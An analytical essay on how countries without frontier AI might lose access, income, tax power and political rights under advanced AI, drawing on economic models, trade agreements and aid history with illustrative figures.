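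The interruption did little lasting damage, partly because customers could switch to older Anthropic models or to other companies' models. In the table's terms, both *s* and *d* were still low. But most of the obvious substitutes were American too, and a broader order could have covered them all. Foreign customers were also lucky that Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, because this meant that Americans lost access too and had good reason to complain. If companies learn to verify nationality, the next order could cut off only foreigners, and few American voters would notice.

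OpenAI released its own flagship in stages. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), a limited set of organisations got the model from 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and business customers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, so it lacks the abilities that a government would care about most. A country where anyone can buy the latest model can therefore still be well behind in what its security services can do with it.

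### Risks without the gains

Leicht argues that countries without frontier AI are heading for the "permanent periphery". This assumes that AI keeps improving quickly, that American developers take most of the profits, and that the best AI comes to decide both economic competition and power between states. Even then, Americans would have some protection, because they elect the government that can tax or restrain the developers, and the tax revenue from AI goes to their treasury. Portuguese and Kenyan voters have neither advantage. Leicht therefore thinks that safe and successful AI could make things worse for the periphery by widening the gap between the countries that control it and everyone else.

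AI can harm a country that hardly uses it. Criminals can attack its hospitals with AI hosted elsewhere. Its exporters have to compete with foreign factories that have cut their costs with AI, and its accountants and designers with cheap AI services. The country is less certain to benefit, because developers build products for customers who have full access and money to spend. Leicht expects countries on the periphery to keep growing at roughly today's pace and to live well by today's standards. But their goods would buy a shrinking share of the world's output, and they would have no say in what the leading countries did next.

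Project Glasswing offers some evidence against him on this point. Its first partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, many of them presumably in software used all over the world. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes such a flaw, a hospital in Nairobi gets the fix for free, even if it never had access to the model. But the benefit reaches other countries only where they use the same software as the partners. None of the partners had a reason to examine a tax system written in Nairobi, but a criminal with an equally capable model might.

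Leicht is most critical of protecting a domestic AI industry, a response that many middle powers find natural. He expects it to go wrong in steps. A government first tells its own offices to buy domestic AI. The domestic product is worse, so firms keep choosing the American one, and the government adds rules that make foreign AI harder to use. Firms that must use worse AI then have higher costs than their foreign competitors, much as expensive energy has hurt manufacturers in some countries. These firms ask for protection too, and it spreads to more industries. After some years the country is so far behind that opening up again would ruin many of its companies, so it stays closed.

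South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries early on and later competed successfully abroad. Leicht replies that they were growing faster than the rest of the world, so the shock of opening up got smaller each year. An ageing European country that shelters from an AI boom would be growing more slowly than the rest of the world, so its shock would get bigger. China is a harder case for him because it kept most American internet companies out for years and now has AI developers close to the frontier. But China also had an enormous home market and rapid growth, which most middle powers lack, so its success may support his point about growth more than it undermines his case against sheltering.

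Leicht's argument is weakest at its first step. A ministry can buy a domestic system for its most sensitive files without banning American AI from the country's factories, and Leicht does not show that one must lead to the other. Governments have long bought domestic weapons and run their own postal services without closing their economies to foreign trade.

Leicht would rather have middle powers trade for access to the best AI. American developers are short of sites and electricity, so a country could host their data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models that run there. Others could offer military bases or key exports, including parts of the chip supply chain. Leicht thinks the United States would find it hard to break a hosting deal, because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. At home, he thinks these countries should follow Denmark, where firms can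 dismiss workers easily and the state supports and retrains them generously.

The events of June are a reason to doubt Leicht's confidence in such deals. The government cut off a product in worldwide use, at real cost to an American company, over a flaw that the company considered trivial. It reversed the decision within three weeks, perhaps partly because of that cost. A data centre abroad would make a cut-off even more expensive, and the host country could at least retaliate by switching off the electricity. But the host's leverage would shrink as the supplier built more data centres elsewhere. Leicht accepts that his plan requires deep technological dependence and some "geopolitical submission". A country that followed it successfully would be rich but still close to the client status described earlier.

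### Following with open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, let people use good AI without renting it. Anyone with enough computers can run a downloaded copy, and nobody can take it back. This especially helps poor countries, which have few military bases or chip factories to trade for access.

Open-weight models are worse than the best closed ones, but perhaps not by much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the frontier by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. Particular abilities can take longer to spread. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. A lag measured from public release also leaves out any time when only favoured customers had the model. If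 they get it two months early and an open-weight equivalent follows three months after the public release, everyone else is five months behind them.

Whether five months matters depends on the use. A school needs a tutor that explains fractions correctly. Once an open-weight model can do that, pupils are no worse off because a better model exists in California, and the lag has only delayed their benefit by a few months. In other uses, people compete through their AI, so the difference between the models matters. A bank's defences have to hold against whatever its attackers are using this month, and a trading firm with the second-fastest analysis may earn nothing from it. Leicht's examples of such contests are cyberattacks, financial trading and selling services on a large scale. A country could therefore run its schools and clinics well on open-weight models while its banks and army were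 in serious trouble.

The same lag also leaves people further behind if progress speeds up. If AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade, a five-month lag would equal a lag of more than four years at the old pace. Many of the contests would then be lost before the open-weight model arrived.

Countries that rely on open weights need developers to keep publishing new models. Leicht doubts that this will last, because training costs are rising faster than the followers' budgets and Chinese firms seem to be giving up their commitment to open models. Chinese developers' progress over the summer suggests that his concern about costs is at least premature. China's draft export rule exempts what is already public, but it doesn't guarantee that the next model will be published. A country that relies on open weights can't lose access overnight, but its model could fall behind as others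 improve. It would then have months rather than hours to look for an alternative.

### A joint model built by allied democracies

The other option is for several democracies to build a frontier model together. Supporters point to Airbus, which European governments backed jointly because none could compete with Boeing alone. A joint project would pool money, researchers and electricity, and no member would have to rent access to a model from the United States or wait for a Chinese company to publish one.

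It would be expensive but not impossible. Suppose it cost $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Canada and South Korea together produce more than $20 trillion a year, so they would pay about 0.6% of their output. They spend several times that on defence.

The money may still be too little, because the largest American technology companies together invest several times $125 billion every year. Leicht also argues that the leaders' advantages compound, much as they do in Sytsma's model. A consortium would start without those advantages and would have to persuade the best researchers to leave companies that pay them extremely well. It would also need huge numbers of advanced chips, most of them designed by American firms whose exports the US government can restrict.

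Airbus is a discouraging precedent on speed. It delivered its first aircraft in 1974 and first delivered more than Boeing in a year in 2003. That pace was workable because a good airliner sells for decades, but a frontier model is out of date within months. Seven governments, each wanting a data centre, a share of the jobs and a veto over safety rules, would find it hard to work as fast as a single company. If they did manage it, they would add another competitor to a race in which, as Rendall and colleagues warn, developers are already tempted to neglect safety. And a country outside the group might gain only a choice of which foreign supplier to depend on. Portugal, for example, would have to ask who could cut it off from the joint model, and whether its own vote counted.

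Most of these objections apply to trying to catch up. They have less force against building a substitute that nobody else can withdraw, even if it is a year behind. In the table's invented figures, a country that relies on AI for half of its output would lose 30% of its total output in a cut-off without a substitute and 5% with one. If the cut-off lasted a year, the substitute would save 25% of a year's output. At a cost of 0.6% of output a year, it would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a cut-off were above about 2.4%. For a country that relies on AI for only 2% of its output, the chance would have to be above about 60%. The project therefore looks wasteful now, though it may look worth the cost later. A government that waits until then will be exposed for the several years it takes to build the substitute.

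A joint model treated as insurance also need not lead to the trap Leicht describes, as long as firms remain free to use the best American model normally. But most firms will then choose the American model, leaving the joint model with few customers to pay for it or report its faults. Governments would have to keep funding a model their own companies preferred not to use, and keep it good enough to take over at a few hours' notice.

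## What people in losing states would earn and own

A country can have full access to the best AI even if most of the income from using it goes abroad. Most people now live on wages, which workers are paid no matter who owns the company. If machines did all the work, the income would go to the machines' owners, who could live anywhere.

### Why full automation lowers the labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that people earn by working. In rich countries it has long stayed between about 60% and 80%. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, attributes this stability to workers and machines depending on each other. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. The essay responds to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty believed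 that machines could already replace workers easily. Trammell and Patel side with his critics, citing a review of 2,419 estimates which found that machines could not easily replace workers, at least in the United States.

They expect this to change once a machine can do everything a worker can. Suppose a robot does the same job as a person and costs $20,000 a year to own and run. No employer will pay a person more than $20,000 a year for that job. If 100 people work alongside 100 robots, the people earn half of the income from the work. With 9,900 robots, they earn 1%, even though nobody's wage has fallen. If robots get cheaper, wages fall too.

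Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe this with a formula that combines human thinking work, H, with the work of AI, A:

S = (β·H^ω + (1 − β)·A^ω)^(1/ω)

S is the total amount of thinking that the economy can use, β is the weight on the human part, and ω measures how well AI can stand in for people. If ω is negative, production always needs some human thinking. If it is positive, AI can do without people. When each input earns in proportion to what it contributes, people receive β·H^ω / (β·H^ω + (1 − β)·A^ω) of the income from thinking work. With β at one half, this gives:

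| Amount of AI work per unit of human work | People's share if AI can replace them (ω = 0.5) | People's share if it cannot (ω = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 9% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.99% |

So the same increase in AI can leave people with almost none of this income or almost all of it, depending on whether some essential task still needs a human. Trammell and Patel agree that the labour share could rise if AI became enormously productive but people remained the bottleneck for some important goods.

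Thinking alone makes nothing, so Growiec and colleagues add physical capital, which includes chips and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. Thinking and physical capital need each other in their model, as hands and hammers do. Once AI has made thinking abundant, hardware is the scarce input, and it earns nearly everything. Labour's share of income tends to zero. The share of AI software may rise for a while, but it eventually tends to zero too. If they are right, a country without a frontier model lacks something that will matter less and less, and what its people should worry about is who owns the factories, robots and data centres. (The model leaves market structure open, and a company with a monopoly on the best AI could keep charging a great deal for it.)

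### The end of catching up

For about 75 years the world's poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel explain that poor countries were making poor use of their workers, so imported machines and methods quickly made those workers more productive. Full automation would end this advantage, because a new robot factory would produce as much in an empty desert as next to a city of ten million people looking for work.

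They conclude that incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person that each country started with. Take a country whose people have one-twentieth of the income and capital of people in the leading country. Under today's conditions, if it grew at 6% a year and the leader at 2%, it would catch up in about 78 years. In a fully automated world, both might grow at 20%. The poorer country would double its income every four years, which no country has done for long, and after 78 years it would still have one-twentieth of the leader's income.

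In theory, losing states could catch up by saving more. When machines build machines, an economy's growth rate is roughly its saving rate times the return on capital. If capital returned 50% a year, a poor country that saved 40% of its income would grow at 20% a year, while a rich country that saved 20% would grow at 10%, and the poor country would close a twentyfold gap in about 34 years. But poor people would have to save twice as large a share of their income as rich people do, and in the past the rich have saved more.

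The poor would probably also get worse returns. Many of the fastest-growing firms are private, and only large investors can buy a stake in them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. A Gulf state's investment fund can buy into an AI company before the company sells shares to the public, but a teacher in Nairobi can't. If she owns anything of value, it is probably a home or a plot of land. Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house is almost uniquely unsuited to profit from automation, because it doesn't help make computers, robots or energy.

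Oil and minerals could help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf for its energy rather than its workers. But the owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and in some countries many of those owners are foreign (about half in South Africa). Trammell and Patel expect that 5% share to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the world, but they think it may stay low for a long time.

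### Countries that live on cheap labour

Some countries might get poorer, rather than just grow no faster than the leader. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show with a small model how one invention can make the world richer and a whole country poorer. The country owns no capital and lives by exporting goods made with cheap labour. World output is

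Y = K^α · L^(1 − α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. A labour-saving invention raises α. If capital is plentiful enough for firms to want the invention, output goes up, but workers get a smaller share of it. With three units of capital for each unit of labour, an increase in α from 0.4 to 0.6 raises output by about 25% and cuts the labour share from 60% to 40%. Total pay falls by about 17%. The exporting country's income falls by 17% too, because its labour is all it has to sell.

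If the winners and losers lived in one country, its government could tax the winners to compensate the losers, but no government can tax shareholders in California to support garment workers in Bangladesh.

Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers' loss may be temporary. The invention makes capital more profitable, so its owners build more of it, and in a model with only capital and labour, workers end up better off. This recovery can fail if land or minerals are scarce, because their owners may take the gain. It also fails if machines can fully replace workers. The return on capital then sets the wage, and in the long run the benefits of progress go to the owners of natural resources.

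The greater danger may be to countries that have not yet started to industrialise. South Korea was so poor half a century ago that outside advisers told it to stick to growing rice. Instead, it sold simple goods made by low-paid workers, used the money and experience to make more complicated ones, and became rich. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that another country could repeat this if robots make the simple goods. They warn of a return to hunger in crowded countries that pay for imported food by exporting manufactured goods.

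The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* cites estimates that automation could eliminate up to 60% of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. The usual alternative is to export services, as India and the Philippines do with their call centres, but AI can do call-centre work before it can sew. AI could still improve poor people's lives a good deal without making their countries rich. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* predicts real gains in areas such as health and farming, but notes that problems in these areas may not be what holds back long-run development.

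### How much would residents receive?

Growiec and colleagues give an equation for the income that a country's residents receive after taxes and public payments. In simpler letters than theirs, it is:

resident income = (1 − u)·W + (1 − t)(1 − f)·C + (1 − v)(1 − g)·A + T

W is all income from human work, C is all income from physical capital, and A now stands for all income from AI. The tax rates are u on income from work, t on income from capital and v on income from AI. Foreigners own a share f of physical capital and a share g of AI. T is the money the state pays out to residents, including whatever it collects from foreign owners.

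The following figures are invented for illustration. Taxes and payments are zero at first, and output rises fivefold after automation.

| Source of income | Before: total | Before: foreign-owned | Before: to residents | After: total | After: foreign-owned | After: to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 60 | none | 60 | 25 | none | 25 |
| Capital | 35 | 20% | 28 | 375 | 70% | 112.5 |
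| AI | 5 | 90% | 0.5 | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| All | 100 | | 88.5 | 500 | | 142.5 |

Residents as a group have 61% more income, but their share of the country's output has fallen from 88.5% to 28.5%. Foreigners' income from the country has risen from 11.5 to 357.5. People who own nothing and live on wages are much poorer, since total wages have fallen from 60 to 25. Official statistics might not show the full change, because they could record less inequality among residents if the largest fortunes belonged to people abroad.

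Most of the difference comes from who owns the physical capital. If residents had kept 80% of it, they would receive 330, even if 95% of AI income went abroad. If they owned all of the AI but only 30% of the physical capital, they would receive 237.5. Their total income would fall below its old level only if foreigners owned more than about 84% of the capital.

A 30% tax on all capital and AI income, paid out to residents, would raise 142.5. Foreign owners would pay 107.25 of this and residents 35.25. Resident income would rise from 142.5 to 249.75, or half of output. People without property would benefit even more, since they would receive a share of the payout on top of their wages.

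The equation leaves out what residents earn on assets abroad. This omission matters little for Mali but a great deal for Norway, whose state fund owns shares in thousands of foreign companies. If residents in the example also held American shares that paid them 50 a year, they could spend 50 more without any action by their own parliament.

### Whether the state is free to tax

Several countries have already promised the United States not to use certain taxes. Cambodia and Malaysia agreed not to impose digital services taxes that "discriminate against U.S. companies in law or in fact", according to KPMG's *Trade agreements with Cambodia, Malaysia, and Thailand* (2025). Both made a similar promise about value-added taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?*. Indonesia accepted a ban on digital services taxes in February 2026, according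 to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, counts Indonesia's among ten such trade agreements with digital provisions that the United States had concluded by August, but says their effect depends on governments implementing them.

Read literally, the Cambodian and Malaysian clauses would permit the tax in the example, because it falls on every owner at the same rate. A tax on AI alone would be riskier. When a bank in Phnom Penh rents a model that runs in Virginia, the seller may have no taxable profit in Cambodia, so taxing the sale itself is one of the few ways to collect revenue from it. But if nearly all the sellers are American, nearly all of the tax falls on Americans, and the US government can call it discriminatory in practice. It did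 so in 2019 with France's digital services tax, although that tax applied to large companies of any nationality.

Indonesia's deal also affects who may own its capital. According to a report carried by the American radio station WIFC, Indonesia agreed not to limit American ownership of local businesses through measures such as forced sales of mining stakes. American investors are also exempt from its rule that resource exporters keep their earnings in the country for a set period. The ownership promise makes it harder to hold down f, the foreign share of capital in the equation, and the exemption lets the income leave sooner. Neither term concerns AGI, and Indonesia may have gained enough in return, but a government that signed such a deal in 2026 could lose far more from it in an automated economy.

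Even a country with no such agreement might lose its tax base as capital moved elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, who puts all new money into one after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade if capital returns 5% a year, or after a year if it returns 100%. Factories that need no skilled workers could also go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space. Korinek and Stiglitz note that multinational companies can already shift their profits on paper to wherever taxes are low.

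A tax can still leave residents better off if some capital leaves. Suppose the 30% tax drove away half of the foreign-owned capital and AI in the example. Residents would receive about 196, compared with 142.5 without the tax, provided their own wages and factories earned as much as before. Those earnings might fall, however, because local factories would depend on foreign AI. If the suppliers withdrew all of it, by choice or on their government's orders, residents could lose more than the tax had brought in.

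Governments could get around capital flight by agreeing on a common tax. They could also tax land, which cannot move, or tax a share of a company's worldwide profit, set by a formula based partly on sales. Trammell and Patel think a global tax on capital would be necessary to stop inequality from growing, and fear that it would become harder to agree on. Other countries can punish a tax haven today because most havens have small economies. But in an automated world, the country that attracted the most capital, which could be the dominant state, might outgrow all the others. A losing state that could tax neither AI nor capital would have to rely on aid from the dominant state, which it might not get.

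### The case for owners in the losing states

The most important number in the worked example, the increase in foreign-owned capital from 20% to 70%, is an assumption. The German factory example in Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought gives a reason to doubt this increase, because the owners could bargain for a good part of what AI adds to the factory's output.

How much they get depends on competition among AI suppliers. Say the factory earns 100 a year, and would earn 300 with AI that costs 10 to run. If several companies offer equally good AI, they undercut one another until the price is close to 10, and the factory's owners keep about 190 of the extra 200. A single supplier could charge nearly 200 and leave the owners hardly better off. A free open-weight model would limit what that supplier could charge. If the factory could earn 250 with the free model, its owners would pay the supplier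 at most about 50 more than the cost of running the free model.

These conditions currently favour the factory. The leading American developers are only months apart, and open-weight models are not far behind. But a government that controlled AGI could end this competition even if no company won it, by setting a minimum price for foreign customers or taking a share of every sale. Washington has tried something similar with hardware. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China.

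Davidson also asks whether American companies could use their profits to buy up most of the world's physical capital. This would raise the foreign-owned share in the equation, but the sellers would not always lose. A family that sold its factory for its true value could buy shares in the purchaser and collect dividends from abroad, so it would lose only if it sold too cheaply. For example, a factory that earns 10 a year might sell for 200 when investors expect a 5% return. If AI then raised its earnings to 30, the new owner would get the extra 20 every year. People who underestimated AGI would be the most likely to sell at the old price.

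All this would be much better for Germany, Japan and South Korea than for Mali or Malawi, which have few factories for AI to improve. The advantage would not last forever, since a German factory is valuable partly because factories are scarce. Once robots in the dominant state could build new factories within months, its companies would have less reason to pay for old ones abroad.

### Wages and ownership in a model of trade

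Countries without much industry might gain in a different way if AI could do office work long before robots could cook, build and farm. The Heckscher-Ohlin model, which economists have used for about a century to study how trade affects wages, shows why. In the model, each country exports goods made with the resources it has plenty of. Taiwan has many engineers and sells chips, while Bangladesh has many workers with little schooling and sells shirts. In the pure form of the model, trade equalises pay for the same kind of work everywhere, so incomes differ between countries only because some have a larger share of educated workers, who earn more.

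One application of this model to AI has two regions, a North with many educated workers and a South with few. AI can replace only the educated workers. As it spreads, educated work becomes cheap and other work becomes relatively scarce, so the extra pay for education shrinks towards zero. The North loses the advantage that made it rich, and average wages in the two regions converge.

Total incomes still diverge, because the North owns most of the AI. The analysis assumes that the North receives 80% of the profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people live in the North and earn 5 each, while 80 live in the South and earn 1 each. After AI arrives, everybody earns a wage of 2 and the owners of AI receive 400 in profit. The North's share of the profit is 16 per person and the South's is 1, so Northerners now have 18 each and Southerners 3. Southerners' incomes have tripled, but the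 gap has widened from 5:1 to 6:1. If the South owned only 3% of the AI, which may be closer to the truth today, the gap would be about 10:1.

In the analysis, the South would have to own about two-thirds of the profits to keep the gap from growing. That fraction depends heavily on how unequal the two regions are at the start. In the small example, the South would need only about 27% of the profits to keep the gap at 5:1, but about 69% to keep it at 1.5:1, because a smaller gap is easier to widen. Both shares are far more than it has. Leasing land to foreign data centres would do little to change this, since the rent and the electricity bill stay much the same however valuable the AI becomes.

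The model's wage result for the South is also optimistic, because workers there gain only while nothing can replace them. A model by Alonso, Berg and colleagues assumes instead that robots replace workers with little schooling, and in it poor countries fall further behind. The wage gains may therefore last only from the arrival of capable AI until robots become cheap. The result for ownership, however, could be too pessimistic, because fierce competition between AI companies would shrink their profits and leave the gains with their customers, as with the German factory.

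### What a delay would cost

Even if every country eventually automated to the same degree, those that did so late would pay for the delay. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has published a model in which poor countries follow the same path as the leading economies but start some years later. A firm replaces a worker when a machine becomes the cheaper way to do the task. As machines get cheaper this happens everywhere, but it happens last where wages are low and machines are expensive to install and run. In simplified form, the delay is:

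delay in years = h × log₂(R)

Here h is the number of years it takes for the cost of machines to halve, and R is how many times higher the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poor country than in the rich one. If costs halve every three years and R is ten, the delay is about ten years. The gap in wages somewhat overstates the difference in labour costs. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle does, but also gets through fewer accounts, so the labour cost per account differs by much less.

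In the main scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to automate and end up growing at 18% a year. Poor countries follow ten years behind. That delay loosely fits the historical record, since poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, while smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. After 25 years, average incomes in low- and middle-income countries outside China are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay, because ten years of growth at 18% multiplies income by about five.

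For the 5.4 billion people in these countries, each year cut from the delay would be worth about $42.6 trillion in today's terms, more than a third of what the world now produces in a year. By the funder's usual way of comparing income with lives, that is as valuable as saving 115 million people.

These sums depend on very fast growth, which requires robots that can do most physical work. Most economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. If it added one point, a ten-year delay would leave incomes about a tenth lower rather than four-fifths lower. The model also leaves out trade, which could help countries that sell minerals or attract tourists. But it assumes that every poor country finishes automating, which is too optimistic because many never finished adopting earlier technologies, including electricity.

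The comparison is with a world without delay, not with today. Poor countries still become much richer in the main scenario, but the gap between them and the leaders widens during the transition and then stays large. Something similar happened after the industrial revolution. In 1800, income per person in Britain was roughly five times that in Mali, and it is now roughly 25 times Mali's.

### Richer but further behind

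Whether the absolute gain makes up for the relative loss depends on what people want to buy. If robots can make as many cars, medicines and solar panels as anyone will pay for, a person with 61% more money can buy more of them, however rich other people are. A family in Malawi that could afford a doctor for the first time would have little reason to care how rich somebody in California was.

Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. Suppose that in the worked example residents and foreign owners each spend a tenth of their income from the country on land there. Before automation, residents spend 8.85 and foreigners 1.15, so residents can afford 88.5% of the land for sale. After automation, residents spend 14.25 and foreigners 35.75, so residents can afford only 28.5%. Although their income has risen, many residents could be priced out of sought-after places such as the coast.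 The government could ban foreign buyers, unless it had signed an agreement not to.

A government's power also depends on what others have. It needs lawyers who can match those of the companies it taxes, and defences that can withstand whoever might attack. In the example, its people's income has risen by 61%, while the income foreign owners draw from its territory has risen to 31 times what it was.

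## What rights a dominant state would grant to foreign populations

Rulers have mostly granted rights to people they needed or feared. A king who needed taxes and soldiers had to offer something in return, and a say in government was sometimes the easiest thing to give. If rights come mainly from this kind of bargaining power, people in losing states would probably have few, because a state with AGI may need nothing from them and have little reason to fear them.

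### Why the rich shared the vote

In nineteenth-century Britain, people who had the vote gave it to people who were likely to tax them. Parliament extended voting rights in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, according to *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000). The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901.

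Acemoglu and Robinson think the elite extended the vote because they feared a revolution and the poor would believe no other promise. In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority that can seldom organise. When the poor occasionally get a chance to revolt, they always win if they try, but the fighting destroys part of the country's wealth. The rich can prevent a revolt by paying the poor or by giving them the vote. The rich will stop paying as soon as the danger has passed, but a poor majority with the vote can tax them every year.

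Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 poor people earn 40 each and 20 rich people earn 340 each. The state can't tax more than 40% of income, because people would hide the rest. If it collects the full 40% and shares it equally, each poor person ends up with 64. After a revolution, each would have 60 a year for good. If the rich pay only in dangerous years, and *q* is the share of years that are dangerous, a poor person's average income (ignoring the preference for money sooner) is:

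40 + 24*q*

If revolt is a danger in one year out of five, the average is 44.8, so the poor do better to revolt while they can. The rich would lose everything in a revolt but keep 244 each under democracy, so they extend the vote. If revolt is a danger in nine years out of ten, the average is 61.6, and the poor settle for payments. This may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state instead of extending the vote.

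Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that people whose power is about to disappear should ask for something that will outlast it, such as the vote. Middle powers may be in this position now, and a Forethought newsletter advises them to bargain while the United States still needs their help to beat China. But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, and argue that people become hard to exclude once they have formed parties, but a state with AGI might find it easy to exclude them.

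Historians have other explanations for the spread of the vote. The elite's values may have changed, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform to gain power for itself. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably played a part, especially in votes for women, but think the threat of revolution mattered most in winning the vote for poor men in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If changing values were a major cause, foreigners have more reason to hope that a dominant state would grant them rights.

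### Rulers who live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their people much. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. One explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for more police. Another is that a country that grows rich by pumping oil may not develop the schools, cities and professions that lead people elsewhere to demand a say in government.

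But oil doesn't always have this effect. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the oil-rich countries of Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning's explanation is that the rich fear voters less when voters can spend oil money instead of taxing the rich. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one. Other political scientists doubt there is a general rule, and trace the link between oil and dictatorship to the history of the Middle East and North Africa.

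Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the equivalent problem with AI the "intelligence curse". The comparison depends partly on who gets the income. Oil money usually goes to the state, so voters can spend it without taking anything from private owners. If AI income goes to shareholders, voters would want to tax it, which gives the shareholders a reason to resist democracy. Oil states also still need people to run the ministries, drive the tanks and guard the palace, but AGI could do these jobs too.

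### What leverage would be left

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) describes AGI as capital that grows without wages, collective bargaining or dependence on people. The table shows how this could affect each source of leverage if robots can also do physical work.

| Source of leverage | What AGI could do to it | What citizens of the dominant state would keep | What people in losing states would keep |
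|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Replace it | Very little | Skills and factories the dominant state hasn't copied yet |
| Taxes | Shift revenue from wages to AI and capital | Very little | Control over land, minerals and foreign-owned capital on their territory |
| Military service | Replace soldiers with autonomous weapons | Very little | Sites for bases |
| Revolt | Make it easier to detect and suppress | Some, while people still serve in the army and police | Little against a distant state |
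| Votes | Nothing directly | All of it, while elections are honest | None, because they never had a vote there |

Leicht argues that votes alone could still give citizens of the dominant state some protection. People in losing states would have no vote there and little protection from its courts. In 2020 the US Supreme Court restated the rule that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. But in 2008 it let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention, because the United States has complete control there even though the land formally belongs to Cuba. If complete control is what matters, people in a country under full American occupation might have a better claim to constitutional rights than people in one that Washington controlled from a distance.

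The losing states' remaining leverage could put them in danger. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with Leicht, the dominant power might want a country's land, a military base or a resource, and a country with no economic leverage could do very little about it. A resource such as a mine gives a government bargaining power only if the government can refuse to sell.

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) contrast this with colonialism, which was brutal but depended on people. Colonial rulers needed workers to pick cotton and dig ore, so the workers could at least refuse. An economy run by AI might bypass people altogether. Lechuga López and Lara expect this to begin well before full automation, as AI systems come to decide who gets credit, insurance and contracts. These systems will favour people whose identity and transactions they can check. A street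 trader with no bank account may be refused a loan even if she is good at her work. Without the loan she creates no records, so she looks even worse to the next lender.

A village that nobody needs may be left alone, which is often better than being exploited. But its people would have no way to get anyone's attention when they wanted something.

### Generosity at 0.3% of income

People also help those they don't need, and AGI could make this very cheap. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year. If its economy became 1,000 times larger and it gave 0.3% of its output to foreigners, they would receive $90 trillion a year, or over $11,000 for each of the roughly 7.9 billion people abroad. That is more than three-quarters of what the world produces today. Growth on that scale would take about 350 years at 2% a year, but only ten if output doubled every year.

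A share of 0.3% is realistic by today's standards. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted $212 billion in official aid from its main donors in 2024, or 0.33% of their national income. The United States gave about $63 billion, or 0.22%. Even if a dominant state gave only 0.03%, each foreigner would still get over $1,100 a year, more than the average income in the very poorest countries.

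Foreign aid donors have not given a larger share of their income as they have grown richer. They gave about 0.5% in the early 1960s, when they were far poorer, and only four countries met the United Nations target of 0.7% in 2024. Donors spent about an eighth of the aid on refugees in their own countries, and much of the rest went where it served their interests. Ukraine received about $15.5 billion, or roughly $400 per person, while direct aid to the least developed countries came to about $35 billion, or roughly $30 per person. Even if aid averaged $11,000, useful allies could therefore receive much more than that, and a country that had annoyed the dominant state could receive nothing.

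Aid can also stop suddenly. In January 2025 the US government froze most of its foreign aid. By March it had cancelled 83% of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency, and in July it closed the agency. It made these cuts even though US aid had cost less than a quarter of one percent of national income. American charities and contractors sued for money they were owed, but patients abroad who had relied on US-funded clinics had no claim to bring. In mid-2025 the OECD expected total aid from all donors to fall by 9–17% that year.

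A discretionary payment, such as those to the nurse's country, gives the recipient no rights, however large it is. If the dominant state meant to keep paying anyway, it could make the payment a legal entitlement at no extra cost, so a refusal would suggest that it valued the power to stop.

Giving foreigners a vote would cost the dominant state far more than giving them money. In the thousandfold economy, Americans would have an average income of about $88 million. If all 8.2 billion people had an equal vote on how to divide the output, they could choose equal shares of about $3.7 million. Americans would then lose about 96% of their income, compared with 0.3% under the gift. They would still be rich, but few electorates have voted for anything like this. AGI could therefore make political equality harder to get even as it makes material generosity cheaper.

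### Reasons for restraint and reasons to dominate

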